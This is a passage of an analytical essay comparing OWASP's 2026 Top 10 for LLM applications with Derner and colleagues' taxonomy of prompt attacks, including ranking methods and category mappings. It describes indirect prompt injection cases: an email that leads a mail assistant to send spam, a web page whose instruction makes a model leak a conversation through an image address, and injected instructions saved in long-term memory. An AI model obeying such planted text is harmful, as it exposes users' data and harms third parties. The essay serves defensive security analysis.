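OWASP released version 1.0 of its Top 10 for Large Language Model (LLM) applications at the start of August 2023 (Paganini, 2023). Version 1.1 followed in October. In it, OWASP (2023) explains that nearly 500 experts proposed 43 threats and cut them to ten through several rounds of voting. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2025 edition dropped model theft and added two entries, one on leaks of the system prompt and one on weaknesses in the databases from which an application fetches documents for its model. OWASP (2026) published the current edition on 3 August 2026. It keeps the same ten categories but renames one and changes the positions of eight.

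OWASP's earlier rankings relied entirely on practitioners' judgement. For the 2026 edition, OWASP also checked that judgement against incident records. According to the security company ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then used automatic classifiers to sort the 6,639 that had enough detail. The practitioners' vote still counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The project's leaders did not want a single noisy year of data to outweigh the votes of hundreds of practitioners, but the incident data can still move an entry when it and the vote differ widely.

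According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the practitioner vote and the incident data differed most on misinformation. Practitioners put it near the bottom and the incident data put it near the top, so it rose from ninth place to seventh. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incident data alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that security teams fight injection so hard that few successful attacks reach a public database.

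That may be right, but the count can't confirm it, because a threat that practitioners overrate would also leave few records. The explanation also fits a little awkwardly with a comment by Steve Wilson, who founded the list. He told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. Both could be true if the software around the model stops most attacks. Still, prompt injection's first place is mainly evidence of what practitioners worry about, and people who cite the ranking as a record of past attacks are misreading it.

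### Matching the two lists

The table pairs each 2026 entry with the closest categories in the taxonomy. The pairings are an interpretation and come from neither OWASP nor Derner and colleagues.

| OWASP 2026 | Closest categories in the taxonomy | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | Prompt injection (model manipulation in 2023) | Good if the attacker types the prompt, poor if the model reads it elsewhere |
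| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | Membership inference, both kinds | Good for deliberate extraction; accidental leaks have no place |
| 3. Excessive agency | None | – |
| 4. Supply chain | None | – |
| 5. Data and model poisoning | Data poisoning (2024 only) | Covers poisoning through conversations only |
| 6. Unbounded consumption | Intensive prompts; model extraction | Good |
| 7. Misinformation | Disinformation; response tampering | Only if somebody intends the falsehood |
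| 8. Hidden context exposure | Membership inference: protected information | Good for the system prompt |
| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | None | – |
| 10. Improper output handling | Evading detection | Partial: both include text that exploits the system reading it |

Supply chain risks come from parts that a developer gets from someone else, such as a ready-made model that an attacker has tampered with. The taxonomy deliberately leaves these out because the attacker needs no prompt. It also omits vector stores, which is harder to defend. Many applications use these stores to hold documents as lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that software can find the passages most similar to a user's question and add them to the text the model reads. An attacker who can add a document to the store can therefore influence the answer.

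Excessive agency means that an application gives its model more functions, permissions or independence than the task requires. OWASP gives the example of a model that only needs to read documents but uses a plugin (an add-on) that can also change and delete them. This is a weakness in the application's design, and the damage may start with an attacker's instruction or a mistake by the model. Some mismatch with the taxonomy is therefore unavoidable, because Derner and colleagues list what attackers do, while OWASP lists what developers can fix. But the taxonomy also offers little on attacks in which a model takes actions. Getting a model to delete a company's files and getting it to gossip about a politician would both fall under prompt injection.

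Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, disputes excessive agency's rise from sixth place to third. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs agency to find and close its own security gaps, so restricting it could make the system less secure. However, OWASP objects only to agency that the task doesn't need, such as the power to delete documents when an assistant only has to summarise them.

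OWASP's "unbounded consumption" category combines two attacks that the taxonomy separates. If an application sets no limit on queries, an attacker can tie up the service, which harms availability, or collect enough answers to copy the model, which harms confidentiality. A developer can limit both attacks with the same quota, so OWASP's grouping is more useful for choosing a defence, but the taxonomy better shows an owner what each attack could harm.

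OWASP's list has no entry for phishing emails, spam or hate speech that a model writes at a user's request, where the victim is someone else. The misinformation entry doesn't cover this misuse, because it mainly concerns people and programs that rely on a model's false output, whether or not the falsehood was intended. Leaving out such misuse makes sense in a guide for application developers, but it would be a serious omission in one for policymakers, who are among the taxonomy's intended readers.

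### Does OWASP describe the interception attacks?

Derner and colleagues cite the 2023 OWASP document as a source for attacks that block or tamper with prompts and responses, and for prompt bloating. Version 1.1 of that document doesn't support the citation well, because it doesn't describe an attacker who discards a user's prompt, rewrites it on its way to the model or blocks the reply.

OWASP's nearest match for response tampering is a warning in its prompt injection entry that a compromised model may act as a "man-in-the-middle", hiding or changing information before the user sees it. The effect on the user would be similar, but the cause is malicious text the model has read, not someone breaking into a connection. For prompt bloating, the nearest entry is denial of service, in which attackers send their own resource-heavy requests to slow a service down or run up its bill, rather than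 padding another person's prompt.

The preprint's reference gives only the year, so Derner and co-authors may have worked from version 1.0. The attacks are also possible, since criminals intercepted internet traffic long before chatbots existed, and a fake ChatGPT app that relays questions to a real model could carry out all of these attacks. Derner and co-authors seem to have derived these categories by asking what could go wrong at each point between user and model. That is a sensible way to find possibilities, but a law firm can't learn from it whether anyone has ever tampered with a lawyer's prompt, and a reader who follows the citation won't find evidence of this.

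### Indirect prompt injection

OWASP defines prompt injection almost as broadly as the 2024 journal version. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the term in the 2026 edition covers input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, even when the input comes from a legitimate user. Unlike the taxonomy, OWASP also separates direct injections, which the attacker types, from indirect ones, such as the hidden line in the CV.

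In one of OWASP's examples, an assistant summarises a person's incoming email. It only needs to read messages, but its plugin can also send them. An attacker emails the person instructions for the model. When the assistant reads the email, it follows the instructions and sends spam from the person's account.

It is difficult to say who the target is here. The attacker manipulates the model, misuses the user's mailbox and sends spam to other people. The taxonomy would count the injection as an attack on the model and the spam as an attack on third parties. It would not count an attack on the user, even though the messages carry the user's name, because all six of its attacks on users require someone positioned between the user and the model, and this attacker needed only an email address.

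Another of OWASP's examples is a bigger problem for the scheme. A user asks a model to summarise a web page, and the page contains an instruction to put an image in the reply. The image's web address contains a summary of the user's conversation, so when the user's browser tries to load the image, it sends that summary to the attacker's server.

The user has lost confidentiality, just as in eavesdropping, but the attacker never had access to the connection, so encrypting it would have made no difference. Refusing to load images from addresses written by the model would have helped, and the 2026 edition now covers this route under improper output handling, according to Invicti. Two attacks can therefore have the same victim and cause the same loss, yet need quite different defences. This weakens the best argument for sorting attacks by target, which is that each target needs its own defences.

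Derner and colleagues could describe the leak as a kill chain, with a prompt injection followed by a form of eavesdropping, or they could widen prompt tampering to include anything an outsider adds to the material a model reads. The second change would be fairly simple, but it stretches the word "tampering", since the user's request and the web page both reached the model unaltered. Neither change easily covers another development that Invicti reports from the 2026 edition. A model may save an injected instruction in its long-term memory and read it again in later sessions, so a single attack can affect many conversations that the attacker never sees.

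Researchers had already described these attacks when the preprint came out. *Not what you've signed up for*, by Greshake and colleagues (2023), covers indirect prompt injection in real applications. OWASP lists it among the references for its prompt injection entry, but the preprint does not cite it. The preprint has no category for indirect prompt injection, which version 1.1 of the OWASP list describes in detail, and it cites OWASP for attacks that version 1.1 does not describe.

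The omission matters more now that many models can use tools. Wilson told ReversingLabs that in 2023 prompt injection had seemed comparable to SQL injection, something developers could largely avoid with enough care, but that this turned out to be false. David C makes the same argument. OWASP's project leaders now advise developers to assume that attackers will fool the model, and to build the rest of the system so that nothing important breaks when they do. To follow that advice, a developer has to know what the model can access. The taxonomy gives an injected sentence the same label whether it produces a silly answer in a plain chat window or empties a mailbox through an assistant that can delete email.

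### Other ways to sort the attacks

Tianyu Cui and colleagues sort risks by the part of the system where they arise. Their framework, summarised in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024), divides 12 risks and 44 narrower topics among four modules: the input, the language model, the toolchain and the output. A developer can see which component to inspect, and the mail assistant's needless ability to send messages clearly belongs in the toolchain. But the attack on that assistant enters through the input, works on the model and does its damage through a tool, so these categories overlap too.

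The input module also distinguishes harmless users who raise unsafe topics from attackers who design prompts to cause bad behaviour. Derner and colleagues do not need this distinction because they define security as protection from malicious actors, but operators need it because their filters have to handle both kinds of prompt through the same interface.

The NIST reference work by Vassilev and colleagues classifies attacks by the attacker's aim, and for generative AI it adds misuse to aims that correspond roughly to the triad. Adding a misuse category would give the taxonomy a definite label for attacks on third parties, which it now labels "any of the three". The category would also cover hate speech, which fits none of Parker's six properties. The label is less informative about the victim, though, because it covers both a person who loses their savings to a phishing email and a person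 who reads a slur.

None of these schemes ranks risks by priority, as OWASP's list is meant to. Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues (2026), in *Securing educational LLMs*, combine a taxonomy of attacks with DREAD, a method that scores threats on factors such as how much damage they could do and how easily an attacker could carry them out. A school could use such scores to decide where to spend a small budget. The taxonomy of Derner and his co-authors gives prompt blocking and malicious code equal standing and does not indicate which is more likely.

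### Citations and the main criticism

On 30 April 2026, the research portal of Delft University of Technology, where Babuška works, showed four citations and 176 downloads for the journal version. The citation count comes from SciVal, a commercial service that measures research output, and is probably low because other databases count differently and some researchers may cite the preprint instead. The download count includes only downloads from the portal.

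The 2026 OWASP edition has an appendix that links its ten risks to nine other frameworks, so that companies can fit them into their existing security programmes. Invicti's list of the nine includes frameworks from NIST and from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, but not this taxonomy.

*A CIA Triad-Based Taxonomy of Prompt Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), an article from Australia in the journal Future Internet, builds on the taxonomy by Derner and colleagues and contains the main published criticism of it. According to the article, the taxonomy laid an important foundation but "lacked depth in analyzing emerging threats" and did not fully address how the attacks work or how to stop them.

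The complaint about defences concerns something Derner and his co-authors never promised. Their stated contributions are a classification, a broad list of attacks with their possible effects, and a basis for later research. They hoped the taxonomy would help others develop defences. The complaint about mechanisms is fairer, because most attacks get one paragraph, mainly about consequences. The complaint about emerging threats is fairer still, because they call the taxonomy comprehensive, and indirect prompt injection was neither obscure nor outside ordinary users' experience.

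The 2025 article does explain more about mechanisms. It describes how an application joins a user's instruction to an attacker's text and passes both to a model that doesn't distinguish between them. It also presents attacks in mathematical notation, where a model is a function *f* that turns a prompt *p* into an output *o = f(p)*, and the attacker writes a prompt *pₐ* whose output *f(pₐ)* is harmful. For leaks, the article adds a function *S(f(p), D)* that measures how closely the output matches some sensitive data *D*. These definitions are clear enough, but they don't explain why one prompt works and another fails. To test a model with *S*, a researcher would still have to choose a similarity measure and decide how close a match counts as a leak.

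The article also includes backdoors planted during training and attacks by people who can see a model's parameters, both of which Derner and colleagues exclude. It therefore answers the complaint about emerging threats partly by adding a different kind of attack, since an attacker who can alter the training is no longer relying on prompts alone.

The article's evidence is mixed. It cites a prompt-hacking competition that collected more than 600,000 adversarial prompts, but other cases are hard to check. It mentions a legal assistant that produced distorted citations and nested prompts that halted a customer service system, but names neither product and gives no dates. The published text still contains a note that a reference is "to be added if available".

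*A CIA Triad-Based Taxonomy of Prompt Attacks on Large Language Models* recommends defences such as checking inputs, training models on hostile prompts, controlling access and limiting the rate of requests. It adds to the taxonomy by linking these defences to the three properties of the triad. However, developers could already get such advice from OWASP, which had published defences for each of its ten risks in 2023. Some of these were very specific, such as giving a mail assistant read-only access or making the user press "send".

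The article also loses information by sorting attacks only by the triad and not by target. It treats prompts that make a model write phishing emails as a threat to the integrity of the model's output. But the output is what the user wanted, and the label doesn't show that the person in danger is whoever opens the email. The taxonomy of Derner and colleagues includes that person as a third party.
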